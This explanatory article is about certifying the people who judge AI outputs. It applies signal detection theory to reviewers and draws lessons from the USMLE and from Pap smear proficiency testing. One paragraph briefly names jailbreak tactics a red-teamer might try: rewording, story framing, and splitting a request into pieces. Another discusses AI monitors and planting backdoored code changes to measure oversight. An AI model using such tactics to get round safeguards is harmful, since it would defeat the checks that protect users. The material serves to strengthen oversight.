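# Certifying that human overseers and raters can judge AI outputs

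## What it means to certify a judge of AI outputs

Companies and governments rely on people to catch the mistakes of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write answers, read medical scans, score job applicants and change computer code. Certification here means a formal finding, based on evidence, that a person meets a stated standard for a stated task. The word has a settled meaning in other fields. Ohio University's *Assessment Glossary*, which takes its terms from the National Council on Measurement in Education, applies it to people who have "demonstrated some level of knowledge and skill in some domain". Surgery is an old domain with familiar examinations, but it is much less obvious what people who check AI outputs should have to demonstrate.

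### Who does the judging

A rater (also called an annotator or labeler) is a person whom a developer pays to label, score or compare AI outputs for training or evaluation. In a typical task, the rater reads a question about whether two medicines are safe to take together, reads two chatbot answers, and picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices and trains the model to give the kind of answer raters preferred. If raters tend to prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the model learns to give fluent wrong answers. The developer therefore relies on the raters' judgment, as does everyone who later uses the model, without knowing it.

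A red-teamer searches an AI system for failures before or after release. For example, a red-teamer might try to get a chatbot to explain how to break into a company's network by rewording the request, hiding it in a story, or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, and then write up whatever works. Developers use these reports when they decide whether a system is ready for release. A red-teamer's work is harder to assess than a rater's because there is no fixed set of outputs to judge. If a red-teamer reports no failures, the system may be safe or the search may have been weak.

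An operational overseer checks a system's outputs or actions while it is in use and can override them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that examines head scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability to each. A radiologist reviews what the tool has marked and changes the report if the tool is wrong. The patient and the hospital depend on that decision. Lawmakers do too, because the European Union's AI Act obliges organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to competent people. AI companies also have overseers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes AI monitors that already do most of the checking of AI research and development work and pass possible problems to human reviewers. A threat that both the monitors and the reviewers miss may harm the public.

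### Four things a certificate might attest

At its weakest, a certificate shows only that its holder received training. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Certificate vs Certification* distinguishes this from certification, since people can receive a certificate of attendance without showing that they mastered the course. Yet training is the easiest thing for an auditor to check. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) imagine a checklist that includes whether overseers have had adequate training and been warned about automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. Overseers could satisfy every item on such a list and still catch no errors. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and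 Manzey, which found that training and instructions had not prevented automation bias, even among experts.

A certificate can go further and attest to knowledge, which a written exam can test. But a candidate who knows that language models invent facts, and which kinds of question provoke it, can still miss an invented fact in a report due in an hour. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction between knowledge and performance in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, and cite a 2024 review that found 16 scales of "AI literacy", only three of which measured performance. Most such scales ask people to rate their own ability.

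To certify that a candidate can detect errors, a tester has to show them outputs, some of them wrong, and count the errors they catch. The tester usually plants these errors deliberately, and they are known as seeded errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum contrast the checklist with an empirical test of this kind, in which overseers monitor a system for a set period and researchers record whether they spot the bad outputs and override them correctly. Such a test costs far more than a checklist because somebody must design and run the study, and it is unclear how often to repeat it when the AI system or the staff change.

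Employers and the public want to know whether the person detects errors on the job. Medical educators have long separated this from test performance. Their usual scheme, Miller's pyramid, has four levels, which *A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education* lists as know, know how, show how and do. The top level is action in real clinical practice. Sweden's proficiency test for dentists who trained abroad follows the same progression. According to *Foreign‐Trained Dentists' Experiences of the Swedish Proficiency Test*, the written and clinical examinations cover knowledge and simulated skill, and actual practice is judged mainly through six months of clinical work afterwards.

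Detection on the job is also the hardest of the four to measure, because an employer can count the errors a reviewer caught but not the ones the reviewer missed. One way around this is to plant errors in live work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes doing this across all the activity of a company's AI agents and reporting the share of planted flaws, such as a backdoored code change, that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers identify. That share measures the monitors and reviewers together, so it does not certify any one reviewer.

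### Why percent correct misleads

Suppose 50 of a system's 1,000 outputs are wrong. A reviewer who approves all 1,000 without reading them is 95% accurate but catches none of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write and test software, gives auditors the rule that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing.

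Three other numbers describe the situation better. Prevalence is the share of outputs that are wrong, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, which is 0 out of 50 for the reviewer who approves everything. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags, here 0 out of 950. Testers need both rates, because a reviewer who flagged all 1,000 outputs would be just as useless despite having a perfect hit rate.

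Real reviewers fall in between. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts check the verdicts of an AI system that assesses videos of teaching, after the researchers had planted errors among the verdicts. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct verdicts. If a reviewer worked at those rates on the 1,000 outputs, the results would compare like this:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs flagged (of 50) | Correct outputs flagged (of 950) | Percent correct |
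|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95.0 |
| Works at the *EduPanel* rates | 22 | 95 | 87.7 |
| Flags everything | 50 | 950 | 5.0 |

The only one of the three reviewers who does any useful checking scores seven points below the one who does none, so an employer who paid or promoted reviewers on percent correct would reward them for not checking. Because errors are rare, only 22 of the middle reviewer's 117 flags are right. These figures assume that the experiment's rates hold at a prevalence of 5%, although about a quarter of its ratings concerned planted errors. That assumption is probably generous, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

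### Discrimination and criterion

Two reviewers can have different hit rates because one is better at detecting errors, or because both detect them equally well but one is more willing to flag an output as wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard part of the psychology of perception, gives a way to tell these cases apart.

The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of how suspect it is. Wrong outputs look more suspect on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because some errors look fine and some correct answers look odd. The reviewer sets a threshold on this scale and flags every output above it. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the threshold, or how much evidence of error the reviewer needs before flagging an output.

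Both can be worked out from the two rates. The formula for discrimination is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 50% gives z = 0, 84% gives about 1, and 10% gives about −1.28. For the experts in *EduPanel*, z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ = −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13. A reviewer who flagged at random would have a d′ of zero. The criterion is minus one half of the sum of the same two numbers, which comes to 0.72. Zero would be neutral, and a positive value means that the reviewer leans towards approval.

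A worked example from Gan and Gan shows why a reviewer's ability to detect errors should be measured separately from their readiness to flag them. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors with a false alarm rate of 5% has a d′ of 1.645. If the same reviewer becomes more suspicious and wrongly flags 20% of correct outputs, the hit rate rises to 78.9% but d′ stays the same. Among the 1,000 outputs in the example, the reviewer now catches 39 errors instead of 25, but raises 190 false alarms instead of about 48. Someone who looked only at the hit rate would conclude that the reviewer had improved a great deal, when only the threshold for flagging an output had changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which the overseers were themselves language models, makes the same point about accuracy scores. A judge's accuracy can change because the judge has become better at telling errors from correct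 outputs or because it has become more suspicious, and the two call for opposite remedies.

Where the line ought to sit depends on prevalence and on the stakes. Peh and colleagues give the standard rule. A reviewer should flag an output when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where

β = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (stakes of handling a correct output rightly ÷ stakes of handling a wrong one rightly)

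With 950 correct outputs and 50 wrong ones, the first term is 19. If a miss and a false alarm matter equally, β is also 19, and a reviewer with a d′ of 1.13 gets the highest percent correct by approving nearly everything and catching about one of the 50 errors. If catching an error matters 19 times as much as leaving a correct output alone, β falls to 1, and the same reviewer should catch about 36 of the 50 errors, with about 270 false alarms. When the error could be a missed brain haemorrhage, the second policy seems closer to what a hospital would want, at least if it has the staff to look into the false alarms.

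Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to human oversight of AI. They argue that oversight reduces risk only if the overseer reliably detects errors, and that researchers should study what affects people's sensitivity (their word for discrimination) separately from what affects their response bias, the general readiness to report an error. On their account, the theory applies easily to inaccurate outputs, but it applies to unfair ones only after somebody has chosen a standard of fairness. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) adds that the design of an AI tool can shift the criterion, because a system's recommendation affects how much evidence the analyst regards as enough. A person certified with one tool may therefore behave differently with another.

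A hit rate or false alarm rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes z infinite, and such rates are common in short tests. A common fix, which Peh and colleagues describe, is to add one half to each count and one to each total. But this gives a misleading result on the 1,000 outputs. The reviewer who approves everything gets an adjusted hit rate of 0.5/51 and an adjusted false alarm rate of 0.5/951, which give a d′ of about 0.94, not far below that of the experts who were really checking. Using equal numbers of wrong and correct items removes the problem, as does reporting the two rates beside d′, which is good practice anyway.

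### What has to stand behind a score

Every test of this kind needs an answer key, a set of reference judgments for marking a candidate's answers. When the tester plants the errors, the key is easy to make because the tester knows where they are. But as Gan and Gan caution, planted errors only measure detection of the kinds of error the tester thought to plant. Detection can vary by kind of error. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 51% of the planted false positives and 40% of the planted false negatives. For errors that arise naturally, experts have to settle the key among themselves, so its reliability depends on how well they agree.

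Reliability is how far a score would stay the same with other test items, other markers or another occasion. Small tests are less reliable. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases measures a d′ of 1.645 with a standard error of about 0.25, so a reviewer with that ability could easily score anywhere from about 1.15 to 2.14. Raising the number of correct cases to 400 cuts the standard error to 0.16. Adding cases of a single kind does not remove all the error, because a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they get, as Peh and colleagues report from research on performance tests.

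The cut score is the lowest passing score. Licensing bodies have formal methods for setting one, but an overseer's cut score can also be based on what the work requires. If a hospital wants 90% of errors caught at a false alarm rate of 5%, the minimum d′ is 2.93 by Gan and Gan's arithmetic, compared with 1.13 for the experts in *EduPanel*.

Validity is how far evidence supports the conclusion that somebody draws from a score. It belongs to the conclusion and not to the test. The same result might be good evidence that a reviewer can find planted mistakes in a quiet room and poor evidence that she will find real ones at the end of a shift. Peh and colleagues lay out the steps between the two: from what the candidate did to a score, from the score to other tasks of the same sort, from those to real work, and from there to a decision about the person. They are candid about how far their own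 test of AI use has got. The scoring step and the placing of the pass mark have some support, all of it from simulations, and the link to real work has none yet. (They work for the institute that is developing the test commercially.)

A sound measure of detection can still fall short of what an employer needs, because an overseer may notice an error without acting on it. The experts in *EduPanel* could revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They did so 21% of the time when the AI's verdict was a planted error and almost as often, 17%, when it was correct. Gaube and colleagues list what else an overseer needs to intervene, including authority and willingness. Ability can also fade after the test. Gan and Gan describe how American regulators deal with this for nuclear reactor operators, who must pass an operating test every year and work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep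 an active licence.

Anyone who is shown a certificate for a rater, a red-teamer or an overseer can put some plain questions to the body that issued it:

- Who took the test: the people who do the work, or volunteers and specialists standing in for them?
- What did they have to judge, and did they have the same tools and the same time as at work?
- Whose answer key did the markers use, and how did its authors settle the doubtful cases?
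- How many of the items were wrong, compared with the share that are wrong in practice?
- Has anybody checked whether the people who score well go on to catch more errors at work?

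## Medical licensing examinations

In the United States, a doctor with an MD degree must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) before a state medical board will grant a full licence. The examination has three parts. Step 1 covers the sciences that underlie medicine. Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK) covers diagnosis and treatment. Step 3, which many candidates take in their first year of hospital training, covers unsupervised patient care. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), a non-profit testing organisation, runs the examination with the Federation of State Medical Boards.

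The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) mainly tests how well candidates apply medical knowledge to written cases, so an exact copy of it would not show whether overseers can detect errors. But its sponsors have had more than thirty years to work out three problems that anyone certifying AI overseers would also face: what to test, where to set the pass mark, and how to answer critics who doubt that passing predicts how well a doctor treats patients.

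### From the job to the exam paper

The work starts with a job analysis, a study of what people in an occupation do, how often they do it and how important it is that they do it well. NBME's *2025/2026 Annual Transparency Report* (2026) describes the latest one for the USMLE, which began in late 2025. Specialists first checked whether the existing list of professional tasks still matched clinical practice. NBME then set out to survey a representative sample of practising physicians about which activities they perform, how often they perform them and how critical each one is. It expected to release the first results no earlier than late 2026.

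Testing bodies usually repeat such a study every five to ten years. Between studies, the USMLE's sponsors had updated their list piecemeal, but NBME says this was no longer enough, for several reasons that include the growing use of AI in clinical work. Even a five-year interval would be far too long for people who check AI systems, because a new model can change what they have to look for.

The job analysis is the basis for a blueprint, which sets how many questions each subject gets. If the analysis found that heart disease was dangerous and that new doctors often dealt with it, the blueprint might give it 12% of the marks, or 24 questions in a test of 200 (the figures are invented). Content can also change for reasons other than the job analysis. In 2025 NBME took part in talks on nutrition education convened by the US Department of Health and Human Services, and in June 2026 the USMLE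 announced stronger nutrition content in all three Steps, before the survey of physicians was due to finish.

Physicians and scientists write the questions, which test makers call items. In a community report, NBME (2026) describes how its staff review the drafts with them to remove flaws that might confuse candidates or introduce bias. If the correct answer is visibly longer than the wrong ones, for example, candidates can use exam technique to pick it out. The USMLE alone has 409 volunteers, some of whom now start from AI-generated drafts. Heather McNaw, who co-chairs the committee on acute care, finds that many of these drafts save time, but that questions with several layers of decision-making are easier to write from scratch. Those questions probably also come closest to testing clinical judgment.

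New questions then go into live examinations without counting towards anyone's result. This pretesting shows how hard a question is and whether stronger candidates do better on it. If, for example, 80% of the best quarter of candidates get a question right, against 45% of the weakest quarter, the question distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones. If the figures are 40% and 55%, the strong candidates have probably noticed a complication that the author missed, and the wording or the answer key needs another look. The same check would help with seeded errors, because an "error" that only the weakest reviewers flag may not be an error.

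Candidates take different versions of the test, called forms, and some forms are harder than others. Equating corrects for this, often using questions that two forms share. Suppose forms A and B each have 200 questions, 40 of them in common, and the candidates who take each form average 30 on the common questions. The two groups therefore seem equally able. If the first group averages 150 on form A and the second averages 146 on form B, then form B is about four marks harder, so if the passing score is 136 on form A, it should be 132 on form B. NBME (2026) also equates the practice tests it sells, so that students can track their progress from one test to the next. Equating through shared questions makes a test less secure, because some questions have to appear more than once.

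### Kane's validity argument

A decision to grant or refuse a licence needs more justification than a well-made exam. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, argued that a testing body should set out each step of its reasoning from answers to decision, as Peh and colleagues do for their test of AI use, and then look for evidence for each one. For example, a candidate answers several hundred questions and receives a Step 2 CK score of 225. The medical board treats 225 as roughly the score she would get on any other set of questions from the same blueprint. It takes that expected score as a sign of how she will treat patients, and on that basis lets her proceed towards a licence.

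| Link | What it assumes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from answers to a score | The answer key is right, conditions were fair and the candidate did her own work | Expert review of the key, pretest results, security checks |
| Generalisation: from that score to the expected score on similar items | The items are a large and fair sample of the blueprint | Estimates of reliability, equating studies |
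| Extrapolation: from the expected score to performance in practice | The knowledge on the test matters in the job | Job analysis, comparisons of scores with later work |
| Decision: from performance to a licence | The cut score is in a sensible place, and the rule does more good than harm | Cut-score studies, rates of wrong passes and wrong failures, effects on patients, candidates and schools |

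Strong evidence for one link does not establish the next. A 1,000-question test on the history of surgery could be extremely reliable but useless for deciding who should operate. The evidence for the USMLE is strongest in the upper half of the table. In *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, Archer, Lynn and colleagues (2016) found that the technical side of licensing tests was well documented, but the wider claims about patient safety were much less so.

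### Choosing the pass mark

The best-known method for setting a cut score bears the name of William Angoff, an American psychometrician. Each judge on an Angoff panel pictures a borderline candidate, someone who knows just enough to deserve to pass. For every question, the judge estimates the chance that this person would answer correctly. The sum of one judge's estimates is the score that this judge expects from the borderline candidate, and the average of the sums is the panel's cut score. With three judges and five questions, it might go like this:

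| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Sum | 3.40 | 2.90 | 3.90 | 3.40 |

The cut score is 3.40 out of 5, or 68%. Since nobody can score 3.4, a candidate needs four correct answers.

Judge B would set the passing score at 58% and Judge C at 78%, or 116 and 156 correct answers on a test of 200 questions. The standard error of the panel's average is the standard deviation of the three sums (0.50) divided by the square root of three, which gives 0.29 marks out of 5, or nearly 12 questions out of 200. If someone as strict as Judge C had replaced Judge B, the cut score would have been 75%. A larger panel reduces this problem, although two large panels can still differ if their members have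 different ideas of what a borderline doctor knows.

Judges also tend to overestimate how often candidates will answer hard questions correctly, and to underestimate it for easy ones. Suppose that borderline candidates get question 5 right only 20% of the time, and that the panel's other estimates are correct. A borderline candidate can then expect 3.15 marks, so the panel has set a higher standard than it meant to. Organisers often show judges the real results and let them revise their estimates. This makes the estimates more realistic, but it also moves the standard towards how well people usually do and away from what a doctor ought to know.

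With the bookmark method, judges don't have to guess how hard each question is. Staff use real results to order the questions from easiest to hardest, and each judge marks the point where a borderline candidate's chance of answering correctly drops below an agreed figure, often two in three. The judges still have to imagine the borderline candidate, and the choice of two in three is arbitrary. A company with experienced AI reviewers might do better with a contrasting-groups study, in which people already known to be good or bad at the work take the test and the company sets the cut score where it best separates the two groups. This requires a reliable way of knowing who is good, which the company often lacks.

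A committee sets the pass marks for the USMLE, with advice from independent panels. Its members include practising physicians, medical teachers, residents and members of the public. The committee raised the Step 2 CK pass mark from 214 to 218 for anyone testing from July 2025, after weighing material that included the panels' advice and surveys of people such as the directors of hospital training programmes (USMLE, 2025). After a similar review, which also covered trends in performance and how the precision of the scores affected who passed, the committee left the Step 1 standard unchanged (USMLE, 2024).

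### Candidates near the line

The standard error of measurement describes how much a person's score would vary from one set of questions to another. Test makers calculate it as

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

The USMLE guidelines on score interpretation give a standard error of about 5 points for both Step 2 CK and Step 3, which is what a standard deviation of 15 points and a reliability of 0.89 would produce. About two thirds of the scores a candidate might get would then fall within 5 points of her true score, the average she would get over endless retests without learning or forgetting anything.

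Far from the pass mark, an error of this size hardly matters. Near it, the result is partly a lottery. If errors follow the standard bell curve, candidates have these chances of passing Step 2 CK under the old and new pass marks:

| True score | Chance of passing at 214 | Chance of passing at 218 |
|---|---|---|
| 208 | 12% | 2% |
| 213 | 42% | 16% |
| 218 | 79% | 50% |
| 223 | 96% | 84% |
| 228 | over 99% | 98% |

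A candidate whose true score is 223, five points above the passing score, still fails one time in six. A candidate whose true score is 213 should fail and usually does, but the USMLE allows four attempts at each Step. If her knowledge stayed the same and the errors were independent, she would have about an even chance of passing at least once. Retakes make good candidates less likely to be kept out by bad luck, but they also let some weak candidates pass.

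The committee's four-point increase in the pass mark was smaller than one standard error, but it more than doubled the risk of failure for somebody at 218. Like a change in a reviewer's criterion, a higher pass mark reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires more or better questions. Very short tests, such as the one for people who read Pap smears, have much larger errors.

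### Do better scores mean better care?

American researchers have tried to test Kane's third link against hospital deaths. Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, studied 60,958 stays in Pennsylvania hospitals for heart attack or heart failure between 2003 and 2009. The doctors in charge were 2,525 graduates of foreign medical schools who had taken Step 2 CK. After adjustment for severity of illness and for features of the doctor and hospital, each extra point on the test was associated with 0.2% lower mortality, and a one-standard-deviation difference, roughly 20 points, with a 4% change in the risk of death.

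In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) combined physicians' scores from all three Steps. Their data covered 150,907 patients with one of five serious conditions, under the care of 1,744 physicians in 170 Pennsylvania hospitals from 2017 to 2019. They used a multilevel model, which accounts for similarities among patients of the same doctor and among doctors in the same hospital. A combined score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99).

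About 2.7% of these patients died. At that rate, an odds ratio of 0.94 means roughly 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from about 0.3 to 2.9. This small difference in each patient's risk would add up to many fewer deaths across a country, if the scores reflect what causes it. In the model, differences between physicians accounted for only 5% of the variation in mortality, compared with 12% for hospitals, so even a perfect test of individual doctors could have predicted little of that variation.

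The 2025 study reanalysed data that Norcini and other researchers had used in a 2024 paper and got almost the same result, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other. In The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a medical blogger raised nine objections to the earlier paper. One is that NBME staff did the work, with money from candidates' fees, on scores that nobody outside NBME can obtain. The same objection applies to the 2025 study, which NBME researchers conducted using data that are not available. Its authors declare no conflicts of interest, although one of them, Alex Mechaber, is NBME's vice president for the USMLE.

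The blogger's most serious objection is that hospital patients are treated by more than one doctor. Colleagues cover the nights, specialists advise, and intensive care staff take over when patients deteriorate. If other people's influence on outcomes were random, it would tend to hide a link between scores and deaths, and the true link would be stronger than the published one. But it may not be random. High scorers get better training posts and then better jobs, with better colleagues and equipment, and patients might do well there whichever doctor was nominally in charge. The multilevel model only partly deals with this, because its estimate for exam scores mixes comparisons between hospitals with comparisons within them. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare each doctor with others in the same hospital.

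Another of the study's results suggests that something is missing from the model. Patients of foreign-trained doctors had 17% lower odds of death than patients of American graduates, a difference as large as that associated with three standard deviations of exam score. Perhaps only the best foreign graduates get posts in American hospitals, or perhaps they see different patients. Since the model doesn't explain this difference, factors missing from it may also contribute to the smaller effect of exam scores.

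British evidence uses a different outcome, penalties from the General Medical Council, which can warn doctors, restrict their practice or remove them from the register. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018) matched these penalties to marks in the postgraduate exams, not licensing exams, that trainees take to become general practitioners or hospital specialists. The study covered five exam papers, each taken by between 17,365 and 37,358 first-time candidates. On average, sanctioned doctors had scored 0.68 standard deviations lower than the rest (Cohen's *d*, which like d′ is a distance between two averages). The odds of a sanction were about 12 times as high for doctors near the bottom of the range of marks as for those near the top.

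The 12-fold figure is less useful for picking out bad doctors than it sounds, because sanctions are rare. In the study's model for the clinical skills paper in general practice, the predicted risk of a sanction is about 4% for a doctor two standard deviations below average and 0.3% for one two standard deviations above. About 96% of doctors with the lower score would therefore have no sanction on record. Part of the gap also reflects differences between groups of doctors, since it shrank to about 0.49 when the researchers compared people of the same sex, ethnicity and place of training. Doctors can also be sanctioned because of a criminal conviction or ill health rather than bad medicine.

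Risk fell steadily as marks rose, across the whole range. If that holds for licensing exams, no natural boundary separates safe doctors from unsafe ones, and a standard-setting panel that chooses a pass mark is deciding how much risk to accept.

Results are weaker when researchers compare exam scores with supervisors' observations. Lombardi, Chidiac and colleagues (2023), in *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, reviewed 92 studies of residents (doctors in specialist training). Step scores often predicted later written exam results well. Step 2 CK scores had correlations of 0.70 to 0.79 with exams during training in one internal medicine study, but 0.02 to 0.12 with supervisors' ratings in a national emergency medicine study. For *Predicting medical graduates' clinical performance using national competency examination results in Indonesia*, senior doctors observed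 209 new graduates for three weeks. The researchers found no correlation between exam results and observed performance in areas that included communication.

Supervisors' ratings may be a less reliable measure of doctors' ability than exams are. Medical Xpress (2024) reported on an American study of specialist certification in which exam scores were associated with patients' outcomes and periodic ratings of trainees were not. An AI company that checked its reviewers' test results against their managers' opinions could have the same problem, and if the two disagreed, it could not tell from that which one to trust. Mammogram readers offer a better comparison, because researchers can compare their test scores with their results in daily work.

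### What the outcome studies leave out

Archer and colleagues wrote their review for the General Medical Council, which was planning a national licensing exam. Of the 73 papers from 2005 to 2015 that they included, only 24 contained evidence about validity. They accepted that better doctors tend to do better on licensing exams, but they found no evidence that patients fare better because a country has introduced one. No country had brought in such an exam in a way that allowed comparison with a control group. Nearly everyone who takes the USMLE also passes in the end. The later British and American studies add more correlations of the same kind and do not provide the missing evidence.

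Kane's fourth link depends on the difference between predicting harm and preventing it. Suppose an exam ranks doctors perfectly but fails almost nobody and doesn't change how anyone studies. Its scores would predict deaths very well, but abolishing it would harm almost no one. To defend an exam as a safeguard, its sponsors need to show that it keeps out people who would have done harm or makes candidates learn things they would otherwise have neglected.

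Evidence on the first of these is hard to get, because people who never pass do not go on to practise. Abulela and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain no such people, and argue that this probably makes the link between scores and deaths look weaker than it is. The argument is fair, since a narrow range of scores usually weakens a correlation. But it assumes that the trend among licensed doctors continues below the pass mark, and this can't be checked because the exam keeps candidates who score there from practising.

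Hospitals can't let unlicensed doctors practise to see how they would perform, so the closest evidence comes from people who fail a licensing exam once and pass later. One emergency medicine study in the review by Lombardi and colleagues found that 46% of residents who had failed Step 1 in medical school had formal problems during training, such as a letter of reprimand or an extra period of training, compared with 18% of other residents. AI companies could get better evidence by letting people who fail a reviewer's test do the work for a few weeks, having somebody else check every output, and counting the errors the failed reviewers miss.

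### The end of the clinical skills test

From 2004 the USMLE also had a practical part, Step 2 Clinical Skills, in which medical students examined and questioned actors who played patients. In the terms of Miller's pyramid, candidates had to show how they would work, as well as what they knew. Wakeford and colleagues mention a petition with 16,000 signatures to abolish the test because of its cost and the lack of evidence that it made patients safer. The sponsors suspended it during the COVID-19 pandemic and cancelled it permanently in January 2021. Liu, Chachad and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum*, attribute the decision partly to a view that the test's cost and stress outweighed its benefits.

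Some evidence supported the exam. Part of the score predicted how supervisors later rated residents' skill in taking histories and examining patients. In a survey after the exam was introduced, over a third of medical educators reported changes to the aims, content or emphasis of their courses, a kind of effect that Archer and colleagues had looked for and seldom found. The British results also favour a clinical test. When Wakeford and colleagues included both general practice tests in one model, a score one standard deviation higher on the clinical test was associated with 43% lower odds of a sanction, compared with 26% for the written test.

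The United States dropped the kind of test that predicted sanctions better in Britain and kept the kind that is cheaper to run. The choice may still have been right, since a better predictor can cost more than the extra information is worth. Any test of AI overseers that uses planted errors will face the same pressure to be dropped for a cheaper one.

### Ranking, coaching and leaked questions

Hospitals also used USMLE scores to choose among applicants for residency. According to a survey that Lombardi and colleagues cite, 94% of residency programmes treated Step 1 as an important factor in deciding whom to interview, and 68% required a minimum score. The exam's sponsors had designed it to decide whether people know enough, and a test that does this well can still be poor at ranking those who pass. With a standard error of 5 points on each score, the difference between two scores has a standard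 error of about 7, so the scores of two equally able applicants will differ by 5 points or more almost half the time.

Programme directors have a reasonable case for ranking applicants by exam score. Liu and colleagues, who oppose the practice, concede that directors see letters of recommendation as subjective and clinical grades as inflated, and a noisy score may be better than either. The British finding that risk falls across the whole range of marks also gives some support to preferring higher scorers. But ranking raises the stakes for everyone, including candidates in no danger of failing. Since 26 January 2022, USMLE has reported Step 1 only as a pass or a fail. Liu and colleagues argue that the pressure has moved to Step 2 CK, which still has a numerical score, and they propose that students take both exams after hospitals have chosen their residents.

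High stakes create demand for coaching. In a 2022 survey cited by Liu and colleagues, 70% of second-year medical students used online resources from outside their school daily or weekly, and fewer than half regularly attended optional classes. Coaching threatens the test's validity if it raises scores without raising competence, for instance by teaching students to recognise the phrases examiners often use for a particular disease. It is less clear how often this happens. One study of osteopathic students, also cited by Liu and colleagues, found that commercial materials did not improve scores. If that is typical, the main harm is that students waste time and money and miss what they would otherwise have learned.

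Leaked questions do more direct damage, because a memorised answer is not evidence of the candidate's ability. In January 2024 the USMLE programme announced that it was invalidating the results of a group of examinees with links to Nepal, after finding a pattern of anomalous performance there. Those affected could take new exams to validate their results. One of them sued, alleging discrimination, and a federal judge declined to restore the scores while the case continued.

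Statisticians can look for leaks by comparing a candidate's marks on old and new questions, or by finding correct answers that came too fast for anyone to have read the question. Such patterns are usually stronger evidence about a group than about any one member. An honest student who practised on a website without knowing that it held stolen questions may show much the same pattern as one who bought them. The USMLE (2025) bulletin for 2026 candidates covers anomalous performance and irregular behaviour under separate headings. The distinction matters because a testing body can have good reason to distrust a score without being able to show that the candidate cheated.

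A leak can also distort the results of candidates who had nothing to do with it. In the equating example, the two groups seemed equally able because they did equally well on the 40 common questions. If those questions had leaked before the second group sat form B, that group would have done better on them and appeared more able than it was. The calculation would then have overestimated form B's difficulty and lowered its pass mark for everybody.

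The sponsors have responded by planning to offer the exam on fewer dates starting in 2028, according to AAIM's *USMLE Issues Letter to Address Transition to Designated Test Dates* (2026), a notice from an association of academic internal medicine departments. In a joint letter, the heads of NBME and the Federation of State Medical Boards defend the change as a way to manage threats to the validity of scores. With fewer dates, fewer people can take the exam after hearing about the questions from someone who has already seen them.

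## The federal proficiency test for reading Pap smears

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, which laboratory staff examine under a microscope for cancer and changes that can lead to it. A cytotechnologist (technologist for short) usually searches the slide first and marks any suspicious cells. Suspicious slides then go to a pathologist, a doctor who makes the final diagnosis. The work is much like checking AI outputs, because most slides are normal and a missed abnormality can be fatal. Everyone who reads Pap smears in the United States must pass a practical test every year. Candidates examine real slides and report what they see, whereas doctors' licensing exams consist mostly of questions about written cases.

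### Seventeen years from law to test

In 1987 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that laboratories were missing cervical cancers, and blamed heavy workloads, poor quality control and badly educated staff. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Proficiency testing under the law evaluates the laboratory as a whole for other work, but for Pap smears the law requires "periodic confirmation and evaluation of the proficiency of individuals", under normal working conditions as far as practicable. *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009), a proposed rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that enforces the law, describes what followed.

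In 1990 CMS proposed a test of 20 slides twice a year with a pass mark of 80%. The final rule of 1992 raised the pass mark to 90% and cut the test to ten slides once a year, which limited the number of slides testing bodies would have to collect. Even so, no national body came forward with a test that met the rules. Each glass slide holds one patient's cells, so nobody can copy it. Three pathologists have to agree on what it shows, and a biopsy has to confirm any precancer or cancer. In 1993 the government looked for a contractor to obtain the 26,000 slides it thought a national test would need, but received no bids. Maryland began testing in 1995, but only for people who read smears from its own residents. Wisconsin won approval for a programme and then abandoned it for lack of slides. National testing began only in 2005, after CMS approved a programme from the Midwest Institute for Medical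 Education.

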